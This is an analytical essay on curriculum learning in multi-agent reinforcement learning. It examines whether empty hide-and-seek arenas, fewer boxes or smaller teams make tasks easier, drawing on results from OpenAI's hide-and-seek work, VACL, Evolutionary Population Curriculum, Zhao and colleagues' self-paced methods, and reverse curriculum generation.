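The agents in the six-stage experiment always had boxes and ramps. If Parker-Holder and colleagues are right that a bare hide-and-seek level is a poor place to start, agents should learn less when a designer removes such objects. OpenAI's researchers removed some of them, and a group at Columbia University trained a hider on maps that sometimes had no obstacles. Neither group set out to test the claim, and no known published experiment has trained agents in an arena that is always empty, so for that case there is only an argument.

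### The argument about the empty arena

Take one hider, one seeker and an open floor, with the full game's scoring of +1 or −1 for each of 144 steps. If the seeker sees the hider for a fraction f of those steps, the hider's return is

144(1 − f) − 144f = 144(1 − 2f)

With nothing to block the view, f is 1 and the return is −144. Running to the far side doesn't help, because the rules set no limit on how far a seeker can see. The best possible hider also gets −144, so an untrained hider's regret is zero. The level is impossible for the hider, and since every episode ends with the same return, a policy gradient algorithm gets no signal to learn from.

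The seeker gets +144 in the same episodes, whatever it does. Neither side can learn from this level, because it is impossible for the hider and already solved for the seeker, so "hardest" is a slightly misleading name for it.

A simplest-first curriculum could get stuck at the level without boxes. In the partial replication by Kamal and colleagues, the curriculum raises the difficulty by one when the agent's reward passes a threshold. A hider that gets −144 in every episode would never pass a threshold above that, so it would never reach a level with a box.

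The argument depends on what counts as being seen. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* defines the hiders' task as avoiding the seekers' line of sight, but doesn't specify whether a hider must also be inside the seeker's 135-degree cone of vision to count as seen. If so, a hider behind the seeker's back is hidden and can earn reward even in the empty arena. A seeker facing a random direction would have the hider in its cone 37.5% of the time, which gives the hider an average return of +36. The hider could also walk behind the seeker during the preparation phase, and would then earn +1 a step until the seeker turned.

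A hider moving at speed u at a distance d circles the seeker at u/d radians per second, so it can stay out of view indefinitely only if it is close enough to circle faster than the seeker can turn. Under this rule, both sides would have something to learn in an empty arena, though perhaps not for long.

### Adding boxes one at a time

If only line of sight counts, a single box may change very little. In the games that Baker and colleagues illustrate, hiders build forts from three boxes, or from two boxes and a wall. A fort with one side missing does little to hide them, because the seeker can walk round to the gap and look in. If a hider on an open floor needs three boxes, the levels with zero, one and two boxes all give −144, and its regret is zero on all of them.

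That would be a problem for ACCEL, which relies on small edits changing regret only a little. Adding the first two boxes would change nothing, but adding the third could raise the best possible return from −144 to nearly +144.

The flat stretch is narrow, though. In mazes, ACCEL makes five edits at a time. If each edit were equally likely to add a box, remove one or move something else, five edits to an empty arena would leave at least three boxes one time in nine. The more serious problem is that ACCEL can only estimate regret. An untrained hider with three boxes will almost never build a fort, so the estimate would stay near zero even once the level was winnable.

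But a single box in the middle of the floor might help the hider more than this reasoning allows. If the seeker circles the box at speed v and distance D, a hider at distance a can stay on the opposite side by moving at only va/D. With the seeker 5 metres from the box and the hider 1 metre from it, the hider needs a fifth of the seeker's speed. This advantage disappears once the seeker comes right up to the box. The hider also can't see the seeker through the box, so it has to guess which way the seeker is moving. A second seeker on the other side would see the hider.

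### Seven versions of the game

An appendix to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* contains the closest thing to an experimental test. Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven versions of the game with the same batch size and counted the stages that appeared.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | random | random | random | 6 |
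| 1 | 3 to 9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | random | random | none | 2 (shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 (shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

In the two versions marked "shields", the hiders learned to run away and use boxes as movable shields, a less sophisticated strategy than building a fort.

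Even the plainest arena has seven boxes, and no version has fewer than three. The results are therefore not direct evidence about levels with no boxes, or about the range between zero and three, where the argument above gives reason to expect a plateau.

With walls in place, one hider and one seeker still went through all six stages, even when the number and shapes of the boxes never changed. When the walls were removed, teams of one to three agents went through only four stages, and one hider and one seeker went through only two.

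Baker and colleagues present these results as evidence that variety helps, but the table supports this less clearly than one might expect. Three of the comparisons reduce variety without removing anything from the level: fixing the boxes with walls present, fixing them without walls, and fixing the starting positions. None of these changes the number of stages. The number drops only in comparisons that remove the walls or teammates.

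This is only weak evidence against their reading. Two of those three comparisons begin at two stages, so the number of stages could not fall much. Removing random walls also removes variety, because the layout no longer changes between episodes. Separating the two effects would require a version with walls that stay in the same place in every episode, which the table doesn't include.

The last row has the least variety, but its two stages have no note about shields, which suggests that these hiders built ordinary forts. If so, fixing the starting positions may have made forts easier to discover, because a hider could succeed by learning one sequence of moves instead of a method that works from any starting position.

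### Why walls mattered more to a lone hider

Baker and colleagues don't explain why losing the walls did more damage in games with one agent on each side, but it may be because a lone hider then has to do all the building. Suppose that random play puts any given box in the right place and locks it with probability 0.05, the figure used earlier for the room with two doors. A fort that needs two boxes then appears by chance once in 400 episodes, and one that needs three appears once in 8,000. An existing wall can reduce the number of boxes needed, and a teammate can fetch one. A lone hider on an open floor has neither, so it has to drag and lock every box itself in the 96 steps of the preparation phase.

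It is also possible that a lone hider without walls doesn't need a shelter. A movable shield can block one seeker's view, but not the views of two or three seekers coming from different sides. Hiders facing a larger team would therefore have more reason to build a closed shelter. Seekers would then have a reason to use ramps, and hiders would have a reason to lock the ramps away. With one seeker, a shield may work well enough that this sequence never begins.

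Building a fort was too hard for the hider if labour was the problem, but if shields worked well, hiding was too easy and the hider had no reason to learn anything better. Hiding was clearly too easy in the early arenas without a boundary, where hiders shielded themselves with boxes and ran away forever.

The table can't show whether labour or pressure from several seekers matters most, because the sizes of both teams change together. An experimenter could separate the two by training three hiders against one seeker, and one hider against three seekers, both without walls. If labour matters most, forts should appear in the first setup. They should appear in the second if pressure matters most, provided that a single hider can build one in time.

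Hiders can manage without walls in favourable conditions. In the variant where food appears inside a central square, Baker and colleagues placed three hiders, two seekers and eight elongated boxes in an open area with no outer walls. The hiders still built forts. This fits both explanations, because they had teammates and faced more than one seeker.

### The same objects, arranged differently

The shapes of the boxes can matter as much as their number. Baker and colleagues give no figures for the effect of the guaranteed minimum of elongated boxes, but a lower minimum presumably slows learning. Suppose an elongated box is three times as long as a cube is wide. Three elongated boxes can then enclose a triangle with a perimeter of nine cube widths. Enclosing the same triangle with cubes would take nine, the most that any level contains.

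So a designer could make a fort much harder to build by replacing three elongated boxes with three cubes, without changing the entity count. The level would be slightly simpler in terms of design complexity, because a cube takes fewer numbers to describe than a box with a separate length and width.

Another variant shows that rules can matter even when the objects stay the same. In Baker and colleagues' food protection game, seekers earn points by collecting 50 food pellets from the middle of a walled area, and hiders lose points when the seekers do. The area has no interior walls but contains seven elongated boxes. Three hiders play against two seekers, who can't move for the first 100 of the 200 steps.

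Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, two hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner of the arena, and the third followed with a box to shut them in. A corner makes a good trap because the outer walls already close two sides.

How long the behaviour took to appear depended on a penalty for hiders that went too close to the walls. With no penalty, it appeared after about 35 billion samples of experience. When the penalty applied only after the preparation phase, it took 70 billion, and when the penalty applied throughout, 140 billion. All three versions had the same entities, and here the one with the simplest rules was the easiest to learn in.

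### Visual Hide and Seek

The idea that bare maps are difficult also appears in *Visual Hide and Seek*, from the same year as OpenAI's work. Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a hider that sees only a first-person picture of its surroundings and moves around a square arena, 14 units on a side, with obstacles to hide behind. The seeker follows a fixed program. It moves towards the hider when the hider is in view, then to the hider's last known position, and otherwise patrols. The hider earns 0.001 for every step it survives and −1 if the seeker touches it, which ends the game.

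In most versions the map never changes. In one, the program varies the number and positions of the obstacles, and Chen and colleagues describe the maps as ranging from "easy (many occlusions) to difficult (few to none occlusions)", where an occlusion is a place where something blocks the view. This description assumes, like the empty-arena argument, that maps with fewer obstacles are harder, and some of these maps may have been completely bare. But it comes from the design of the experiment, and Chen and colleagues don't report how the hider did on bare maps compared with crowded ones.

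They trained each hider for 8 million steps and tested it in 100 games of up to 1,000 steps. They also checked whether a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal activity could determine if the seeker could currently see the hider.

| Version | Average steps survived | Games survived to the end | Accuracy of the visibility classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster hider | 526 | 34% | 78% |
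| Basic | 500 | 45% | 75% |
| Faster hider, rewarded for staying unseen | 406 | 33% | 63% |
| Random seeker patrol and random maps | 291 | 18% | 95% |
| Random seeker patrol | 277 | 23% | 95% |
| Rewarded for staying unseen | 236 | 19% | 95% |
| Slower hider | 73 | 1% | 81% |

Hiders with random, untrained behaviour survived for between 35 and 48 steps on average and never lasted a whole game.

Comparing the two versions with a random patrol shows the effect of random maps. The hider survived slightly longer on random maps but got through fewer whole games, though the gap of about five games in a hundred could easily be chance. The random maps also included crowded ones, whose benefit may have offset any harm from bare maps.

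The hider can win this game on an empty map, because it only has to avoid being touched. The basic hider moves at 2 units a second and the seeker at 1.5, and the hider learned to turn away and run. The slower hider, at 1 unit a second, couldn't rely on running, and it spent more of its time in positions where neither agent could see the other and an obstacle was in view. Obstacles therefore seem to matter most to a hider that can't outrun the seeker, although the slower hider almost always lost even with them.

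The versions with a reward for staying unseen are closer to OpenAI's game. They add 0.001 for each step in which the seeker can't see the hider and subtract 0.001 for each step in which it can. While the seeker can see the hider, the penalty cancels the reward for surviving. On a bare map, surviving another step in full view would only delay the hider's −1.

The classifier results are relevant to the two-stage games in OpenAI's table. The hiders that survived for a moderate time had the most informative internal activity. Those that survived longest scored lower, as did the slower hider that almost always lost. Chen and colleagues conclude that a moderate disadvantage makes an agent learn more about its surroundings, while a severe one disrupts learning. This fits the idea that a lone hider with a good enough shield has no reason to learn to build a fort. However, the pattern comes from seven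 versions that differ in their maps, rewards and seekers as well as in difficulty.

### A small room that still produced four stages

The quadrant environment, as Baker and colleagues call it, is the best evidence against a general rule that simpler hide-and-seek is harder. One corner of the arena is a room with one or two doors. The interior walls are fixed, and only the door positions vary. Two cubic boxes start inside the room, and a single ramp starts inside or outside it. The hiders can start anywhere, but the seekers always start outside the room. With two agents on each side, as in the games that Baker and colleagues illustrate, there are seven entities besides the walls, and the full game always has at least that many.

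The agents still went through four stages. After the usual running and chasing, the hiders learned to push the boxes into the doorways and lock them. The seekers then learned to drag the ramp to the outside of the room and jump over the wall. Agents can't lock ramps in this version, so the hiders learned to pull the ramp into the room before shutting the doors. In an illustrated game, one hider brought in the ramp while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate.

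The sequence probably ended there because the seekers had nothing left to try. Box surfing requires a ramp and a loose box, but by then both boxes were in the doorways and the ramp was inside the room. So four stages may be all that the quadrant room allows, while the wall-less arena may allow more than the four seen there.

This room is much like the toy room with two doors described earlier, and it has just enough boxes. By the same calculation, two boxes pushed at random shut a room with one door in almost 10% of episodes, versus 0.5% with two doors. Because the number of doors varies, a beginner gets easy episodes mixed in with the hard ones. The same four stages also appeared in the room with one box and one ramp in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, so agents can learn a good deal in a very sparse level if it has the right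 objects.

The amount of open floor also matters. In *AutoDIME*, a paper mainly about a program that learns to choose levels, Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) used the quadrant room but enlarged the arena from 6 metres to 9. They explain that this makes skills harder to discover because an agent first has to move an object in a useful way by chance, which happens less often in a larger space. They also lengthened episodes from 80 steps to 160 to give the agents time to cross the floor.

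When the program placed the boxes and ramp at random, hiders soon learned to barricade themselves in. But seekers learned to use the ramp in only 60% of the training runs, and hiders learned to defend against it in only 25%. Kanitscheider and Edwards don't report matching runs in the 6-metre arena, so these figures don't measure the effect of arena size. By a rough estimate, the longer episodes should have made up for most of that effect. The larger arena has 2.25 times as much floor, so an agent is 44% as likely to bump into a given object in a given time as in the smaller one, and doubling the time raises that to about 89%. The low success rates may be due as much to the difficulty of the ramp strategies as to the extra floor.

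*SRL* reports that, in a direct comparison in the full game, doubling the arena's size without lengthening the episodes almost doubled the training time needed to reach ramp defence. Changing an arena's size changes one number in its description but not the number of entities, so a small arena is as simple as a large one by that measure. It is easier to learn in because its objects are closer together.

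### What a count of stages measures

The number of stages measures how long the two sides kept finding counters to each other's strategies, so the drop from six stages to two does not measure how much harder the game became without walls. A contest can end early because the next strategy is too hard to discover, because one side already wins, or because the level allows no further strategies.

Adding things to the game can also coincide with fewer levels of skill. In another food variant, Baker and colleagues placed five food pellets in the middle of the arena and let hiders eat them only while hidden. They describe four levels of skill in that game, compared with six in the ordinary one. The pellets may have slowed the agents' progress, or the runs may have been shorter.

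The length of the runs could also have affected the results of the seven versions. Box surfing appeared only after 380 million episodes in the main experiment, so a slower or shorter run might end at four stages, before surfing had time to appear. Baker and colleagues kept the batch size constant across the versions, but they don't report the lengths of the runs or the agents' rewards. Without the rewards, we can't tell whether the lone hiders with shields were usually winning or losing.

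A direct test would need a fixed opponent, because in self-play a hider's results get worse whenever the seeker improves. An experimenter could take one trained seeker, stop its learning, and train new hiders against it in open arenas with zero to nine boxes. The hiders' returns after equal amounts of training would show how difficulty changes with the number of boxes. Repeating this with three seekers would show whether a shield is enough only against a single seeker.

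If only line of sight matters, hiders' returns in the empty arena should stay at −144 however long they train. Against one seeker, returns might start to rise with the first box, while against three they might stay flat until there are enough boxes to build a fort. But if hiders in the empty arena improved by circling behind the seeker, the simplest level would be a usable starting point.

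## Whether fewer agents make an easier task

In the hide-and-seek games without walls, teams of one to three agents went through more stages than one hider and one seeker did. Researchers usually assume that a smaller team of cooperating agents is easier to train, so they use a simplest-first curriculum that starts with a few agents and adds more. With this kind of curriculum, 100 agents learned to spread out over 100 landmarks, but in a very similar task, agents trained the same way learned nothing. The main difference between the two tasks is whether the number of landmarks grows with the team.

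### Why designers start with small teams

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can make 5 moves, two agents have 25 combinations and ten have nearly 10 million. Each agent still picks from only 5 moves, but when the reward depends on the whole combination, adding agents makes random play less likely to find a good one.

Each agent's environment also keeps changing, because its teammates change their behaviour as they learn. A move that worked while a teammate stood still may cause a collision once the teammate starts to move. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of policy gradients can grow exponentially with the number of agents, which makes the gradient estimated from each batch of experience less reliable.

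Training a small team first helps only if what it learns carries over to a larger one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *From Few to More*, argue that it often does, because an agent in a crowd usually sees and interacts with only a few others at a time. A large battle also becomes a small one as soldiers die.

These arguments are about how hard it is to learn in a large team, but they leave out the possibility that a large team has an easier task.

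The assumption that fewer agents make an easier task is still common. *SPECTra* (2025) describes varying the number of agents as a standard way to set difficulty in multi-agent curricula, and the review *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that growing teams from small to large lets agents adapt gradually to complex interactions.

### Growing the team and the task together

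Wang and colleagues tested their approach in the video game StarCraft II, with a battle of 15 units against 15 as the target task. Their agents first fought 5 against 5, then 10 against 10. An ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs, so they designed one that processes each of the other units separately and combines the results. This let them load the network trained in one battle into the next, which worked better than two other ways of passing on experience. With one of their two learning algorithms, agents trained only on the largest battle never won, even after 7.5 million steps, as many as the whole curriculum used.

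Wang and colleagues also trained armies of 50 in a simpler battle simulator, in five stages that began with 10 against 10. With the curriculum, agents killed more enemies in all 12 combinations of learning algorithm and network. In the best case, they killed all 50 enemies and kept about 20 of their own, whereas agents trained from scratch killed 32 and lost almost all of their own. Wang and colleagues set the stages by hand and describe this choice as critical to performance.

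The basic version of Evolutionary Population Curriculum doubles the team at each stage by copying every agent. The agents that do best in a small team may not adapt best to a larger one, so the full version trains several teams in parallel, combines them in pairs, trains the combined teams further, and keeps those that score highest.

In one game that Long and colleagues used, N agents must occupy N food locations. The curriculum started with 3 agents and doubled the number until it reached 24. Agents that trained in a team of 24 from the start, with the same kind of network and the same total number of episodes, occupied 27% of the locations. Doubling alone raised this to 56%, and also selecting the most adaptable teams raised it to 57%. Selection made a bigger difference in a battle between two teams of 16, where it increased the average score against the same opponents from 109 to 190.

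In another game, wolves chase sheep while the sheep look for grass. As the game grew from 5 animals to 40, the average score of the wolves rose from 1.4 to 61.4, and that of the sheep fell from 8.4 to −44.1. To a wolf, extra sheep are extra prey, while to a sheep, extra wolves are extra danger. (Both sides also kept learning between stages, so the numbers of animals may not explain the whole change.)

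### VACL: 100 agents and 100 landmarks

*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced VACL, the most successful few-to-many method in this group. VACL varies both the number of agents and the starting positions of agents, landmarks and other objects. (This is a different Chen from the one who led *Visual Hide and Seek*.)

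The method starts from an inequality. Let V be the agents' success rate on a layout, p the target distribution, which covers all possible layouts evenly, and q the distribution of layouts in current training. The average success rate on the target is

E_p[V] = E_q[(p/q)V] ≥ E_q[V] + E_q[V log(p/q)]

because any positive number x is at least 1 + log x. Ordinary training raises the first term on the right. The curriculum raises the second by shifting practice towards layouts that are still too rare in training. Since V multiplies the logarithm, a layout on which the agents always fail contributes nothing, so the curriculum spreads outwards from layouts they can already handle.

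Chen and colleagues call this part of the method task expansion. It starts with very easy layouts, such as those where every landmark has an agent nearby. The program sorts layouts into solved, active and unsolved by success rate. Whenever an active layout becomes solved, the program makes new ones by moving the layout's positions away from those of other solved layouts and adding a little random noise. It discards physically impossible layouts, such as those with a landmark inside a wall. When Chen and colleagues generated new layouts from active ones instead, training failed because too many of them were unsolvable.

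The other part, entity progression, increases the number of agents, usually by doubling it. The program gradually moves training from the old team size to the new one, so for a while the agents practise on both. An abrupt switch caused a large drop in performance. Chen and colleagues justify going from fewer agents to more by assuming that problems with more agents are generally harder.

In VACL's main test, n agents must occupy n landmarks. The team gets a reward of 4 only when it covers all of them, and loses 1 when agents collide. With 100 agents, VACL covered 98% of the landmarks. With 24, it covered 97.6%, while the older Evolutionary Population Curriculum covered 57% even with dense rewards. The curriculum may not explain the whole gap, because VACL trains one network for all agents and the older method trains a separate network for each.

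These results are weaker evidence for starting with few agents than they seem. When Chen and colleagues grew the team from 4 agents to 8 but used random layouts throughout, training made little progress. In teams of 2 and 4 that never grew, task expansion alone still beat the other methods. Much of the improvement therefore came from the easy layouts. The comparison between gradual and abrupt growth doesn't test whether starting with few agents helps, since both versions go from few to many.

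VACL's best-known hide-and-seek result is evidence for easy starting positions rather than smaller teams, because the number of agents never changed. In Ramp-Use, a single seeker must use a ramp to get into a closed room where a hider sits still. Training starts with the ramp against the wall and the seeker next to it. After 25 million steps, VACL succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an older method that also starts near the goal and moves outwards, and 15.3% for training on random layouts.

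### Agents before boxes

Chen and colleagues also trained teams to lock every box in an arena and return to their starting places. With two agents and two boxes, VACL reached a success rate of 97%, while no other method exceeded about 5%. The target task had four agents and four boxes, and doubling the agents first worked much better than doubling the boxes first.

Both routes pass through a level with six entities, so counting entities doesn't favor either one. A rough calculation suggests why the order matters. Suppose an agent acting at random locks any given box with probability 0.1, independently of the others. With m agents, a given box ends up locked with probability 1 − 0.9^m, and all b boxes are locked with probability (1 − 0.9^m)^b.

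| Stage | Agents first | Boxes first |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, two boxes | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Middle stage | 11.8% | 0.13% |
| Four agents, four boxes | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Adding agents first makes the middle stage easier than the start, while adding boxes first makes that stage about ten times harder than the target. The calculation ignores the trip back, which every added agent has to make, and it assumes random agents, although they are no longer random by the time the team grows. But the result fits the distinction between means and requirements, since an extra agent is mostly a means and an extra box is a requirement.

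Chen and colleagues recommend adding agents before objects as a general rule. This is good advice when more agents make the task easier, but Chen and colleagues assume that more agents make it harder.

### More agents for the same job

Zhao and colleagues challenge the assumption that fewer agents make a task easier. They kept the job the same and varied the number of agents. Their first target task had 8 agents and 8 landmarks. At each step, the team's reward was the number of landmarks it covered, or zero if it covered fewer than 4.

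Few agents are a poor start here. Suppose that at a given moment each agent sits on a random landmark with probability 0.2 and is otherwise somewhere useless. A team of four gets a reward only if all four agents are on landmarks and no two share one, which has probability

0.2^4 × (8 × 7 × 6 × 5)/8^4 ≈ 0.07%

The chance of covering at least four landmarks is 2.6% with 8 agents, 11% with 12, and 39% with 20. With three or fewer agents, no policy can earn any reward.

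Their second task, the XOR game, is instead easier with fewer players. Each of n players picks one of n actions, and the team gets a reward only if all the players pick different ones. Of the n^n combinations, n! succeed, so random play wins with probability n!/n^n. This is 50% for 2 players and 0.04% for 10. For the target of 20 players, it is about one in 43 million, and the runs lasted only about 10 million steps.

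The third benchmark was a set of StarCraft battles in which the only reward came at the end, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The table compares six ways of choosing the number of agents. The linear schedule increased the number during training in the first two tasks and decreased it in StarCraft. ALPGMM is an older program that favours team sizes where the agents' returns have recently changed most. The two self-paced methods are Zhao and colleagues' own. Each score is the average result on the target task over all of training.

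| Method | Landmarks, 8 agents | XOR, 20 players | StarCraft, 5 v 5 | StarCraft, 8 v 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Linear schedule | 0 | 26.8 | 25% | 25% |
| VACL, adapted to choose team size | 24.4 | 0 | 47% | 22% |
| ALPGMM | 24.7 | 104.8 | 55% | 28% |
| Self-paced, by return | 27.5 | 141.5 | 54% | 11% |
| Self-paced, by critic loss | 33.4 | 143.1 | 55% | 31% |

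In the landmark task, agents trained from few to many never learned anything useful. All four methods that worked used larger teams than the target for at least part of training. Zhao and colleagues think that starting with few agents made the problem worse, but the scores can't show this, because training with 8 agents throughout also scored 0. In an earlier version of the paper, they report limiting team size in every curriculum, with a minimum of 6 in this task. If so, the few-to-many schedule only went from 6 agents to 8. By the calculation above, a random team of 6 earns a reward 0.7% of the time, so 6 agents was a slightly worse starting point than the target of 8.

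The earlier version also includes a curriculum that picked team sizes at random, averaging about 11 agents. It worked surprisingly well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having more agents. But practice with the target number is also necessary. ALPGMM mostly trained teams of more than 14 and got the highest returns in training, yet it did worse on the target than the self-paced methods, which moved back to 8.

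In the XOR game, the few-to-many schedule eventually found the best policy, but it was slow because it worked through every team size. The self-paced methods found it sooner by skipping some sizes.

In StarCraft, agents trained first in large teams and then in smaller ones sometimes won, whereas agents trained without a curriculum never did. This suggests that large teams can be a useful start in a battle, but it doesn't show that they are a better start than small ones, since Zhao and colleagues didn't run the opposite schedule there. They chose a decreasing schedule to make their baselines more varied, and it was the weakest of the five curricula in the 5 v 5 battle.

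### Choosing team size by critic loss

Both self-paced methods draw the number of agents from a bell curve and move the curve during training. While the team's average return is below a threshold, they move the curve towards more useful team sizes. Once the return passes the threshold, they move it towards the target, pausing whenever performance falls too low. A limit on each move keeps the new mix of team sizes close to the old one. Zhao and colleagues usually set the threshold at about 80% of the return they expect on the target task.

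The two methods differ in what counts as useful. The first favours team sizes with high returns, which can lead to teams so large that they have nothing left to learn, as in the earlier example of unlimited agents.

The second uses the critic, another name for the value function that predicts the return. Its measure of learning progress for a team of c agents is

LP(c) = ½ E[(R − V(s))²]

where R is the return the team actually gets from situation s and V(s) is the critic's prediction. The idea is that predictions are poor where the agents' behaviour is still changing, and become accurate once learning has settled.

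Suppose a team wins with probability p, gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the critic correctly predicts p. The measure then equals p(1−p)/2, half the learnability. Like learnability, it can stay high when outcomes depend on luck.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that critic loss is a steadier measure than return, because every step of an episode contributes to the loss, while each episode gives only one return. In most of their comparisons, the critic loss varied less than the return. That isn't strong evidence, since the loss is a squared prediction error and the return is a sum of rewards, which are on different scales.

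The measure also needs a reasonable initial mix of team sizes. If none of them ever earns a reward, the critic soon learns to predict zero, and the loss can't guide the choice of team size. Zhao and colleagues centred the initial mix above the target in StarCraft and in the landmark task, where they used 10 agents for a target of 8. In the XOR game, they centred it on 6 players for a target of 20. Training began on the easier side in each case, so the method didn't have to determine from scratch whether more agents help.

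### Why large teams blur credit

Cooperating agents usually share one reward. Credit assignment is the problem of working out whose actions earned it, and it gets harder as the team grows. When a team is rewarded for covering enough landmarks, a policy gradient algorithm makes every agent's actions more likely, including those of agents that wandered about uselessly. If the agents' contributions to the reward vary independently and by the same amount, each agent accounts for an eighth of the reward's variance in a team of 8 and a twentieth in a team of 20, and the rest is noise in that agent's learning signal.

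Overlap makes this worse when the number of landmarks is fixed. Take a partly trained team in which each agent sits on a random landmark with probability 0.9. The chance that no teammate is on the same landmark as a given agent is

(1 − 0.9/8)^(n−1)

An agent that leaves its landmark would change the number covered 43% of the time in a team of 8 and 10% of the time in a team of 20. An agent in the larger team would therefore get almost no feedback about whether to stay.

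Agents trained in large teams may also learn habits that work badly in small ones. Twenty agents can double up on landmarks and still cover all eight, but in a team of eight, every agent that doubles up leaves a landmark empty. An agent trained only in large teams has had little reason to check where its teammates are going.

Zhao and colleagues blame credit assignment for the weak results of the many-to-few schedule in StarCraft, where agents won often in training but did much worse on the target. That explanation is reasonable, but they don't test it separately, and the fixed schedule may also have changed the team size too fast or too slowly. One could test the credit assignment explanation by rewarding each agent for its own contribution and seeing whether the disadvantage of large teams disappears.

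Starting with a larger team makes success by chance more likely, but each agent learns less about its own behaviour from each success. The best starting size is probably above the target size, but not so far above it that individual agents hardly affect the result.

### What else grows with the team

VACL and the work of Zhao and colleagues seem to conflict mostly because they handle the number of landmarks differently. In VACL, Chen and colleagues add a landmark with every agent and require the team to cover them all, while Zhao and colleagues keep eight landmarks and require the team to cover only four. The table shows how the same random agents, each on a random landmark with probability 0.2, do in both versions. It also includes the XOR game.

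| Agents | Eight landmarks, at least four covered | One landmark per agent, all covered | XOR game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | 2% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 0.015% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 1 in 163 million | 0.24% |
| 12 | 11% | 1 in 4.5 trillion | 0.005% |

With eight fixed landmarks, an extra agent only helps at this stage, so the task gets easier as the team grows. When each extra agent comes with another landmark, the team also has another requirement to meet, and the task gets harder very quickly. In the XOR game, each new player adds another action that somebody must choose and another chance of a clash.

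The middle column also helps explain why growing the team from 4 agents to 8 wasn't enough for Chen and colleagues. Even with 4 agents, a random team would cover all four landmarks only about once in 6,700 tries. Agents that begin next to the landmarks succeed far more often.

The same distinction applies to the StarCraft experiments. Wang and colleagues enlarged both armies together, so a team of 5 faced only 5 enemies. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of agents on the learning side. If the enemy force stayed the same size, as the high win rates of large teams in training suggest, extra agents made the battle easier. The two groups could therefore succeed with opposite schedules in the same game.

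The linear schedule in the landmark task thus represents the earlier curricula poorly, although Zhao and colleagues present it as a summary of them. It follows the same order of team sizes but doesn't enlarge the task along with the team. None of these papers compares the two routes to the same target. An experimenter could train agents for a target of 8 agents and 8 landmarks, starting one run with 2 agents and 2 landmarks and another with 16 agents and 8 landmarks, with the same rewards and amount of experience in both.

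### Agent-number curricula since 2025

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) deals more directly with the shifting behaviour of teammates. Two agents first learn to collect pellets together. New agents then join one at a time, each learning from scratch while the earlier agents' policies stay fixed. This gives the new agent a stationary environment, but the earlier agents can't adapt to it. The method is mainly for crowded scenes with more than four agents, where extra agents are likely to get in each other's way.

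Other agents can also be obstacles in a race. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a curriculum in which the opponents are at first invisible and can't collide with the learner. They become visible and solid after the learner has learned to fly the course well on its own. Training also begins with gates twice the normal size, and the share of episodes that start from the starting line rises from 5% to 95%. Removing the opponents makes the task easier but still teaches most of the necessary skills, because the learner can finish the course without them, whereas a hider without boxes has no such task to practise.

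Lin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CCL*, focus more on the tasks. Their method generates useful subtasks with an evolutionary algorithm, adjusts intermediate tasks for individual agents, and changes the environment as the agents improve. They report better results than existing methods on five cooperative tasks with sparse rewards, some of them in the hide-and-seek environment.

Training may also be possible without changing team size. In *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026), four agents learn to collect objects, and copies of their policies then form teams of other sizes. This requires observations whose form doesn't depend on the number of agents. In a test with four agents, such observations led to almost the same rewards as observations that identified each teammate separately. Copying policies should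 work best when a larger team can divide the job into parts like those the four agents practised.

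## Choosing a starting level by measuring the learner

Zhao and colleagues could start each experiment with a useful team size because they knew whether extra agents made the task easier. A designer with a new game may not know whether another agent, box or wall will make it easier. Several methods reduce the need for this knowledge by measuring how the agent plays and using the results to choose its starting positions, levels or opponents, though each method still depends on something the designer supplies.

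### Starting next to success

Narvekar and colleagues trace the practice of starting an agent beside the goal, and gradually moving the start back, to an early method called learning from easy missions. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated it. Their program needs one example of the finished task, such as a key already turned in its lock, and then repeats four steps:

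1. Starting from the positions on its list, at first only the finished one, it makes short runs of 50 random actions until it has collected 10,000 positions.
2. It picks 200 of these at random and adds 100 useful positions from earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget them.
3. The agent trains from these 300 positions.
4. The program keeps the positions from which the agent succeeded in 10% to 90% of its attempts, and they become the new list.

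Using random actions guarantees that every new position is physically possible, whereas small random changes to a robot arm's joint angles could leave its hand inside a solid object.

Florensa and colleagues tested the reverse curriculum on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to slide a ring onto a tight peg or turn a key in a lock. Agents trained from starting positions spread evenly within 40 centimetres of the target succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key. Those successes came from positions where the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. Agents trained with the reverse curriculum also succeeded from many distant positions. The peg and the lock were the same throughout, so the early tasks were easier but no simpler in design.

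An extra reward for getting closer to the goal did not help with the ring task and made the key task considerably harder to learn. The robot has to insert the key, turn it, push it forward and turn it back, so distance to the goal is a misleading measure of progress.

The method fails when the agent can't undo its actions. If the task is to push a block off a ledge, random actions that begin with the block on the floor will probably never put it back on the ledge. The starting positions also spread outwards in all directions, which wastes effort if the real starting point is far away in one of them. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) add that a biased set of starting positions can slow the spread or make the agent overfit. They address this by training several agents at once and regularly swapping the agents' value functions.

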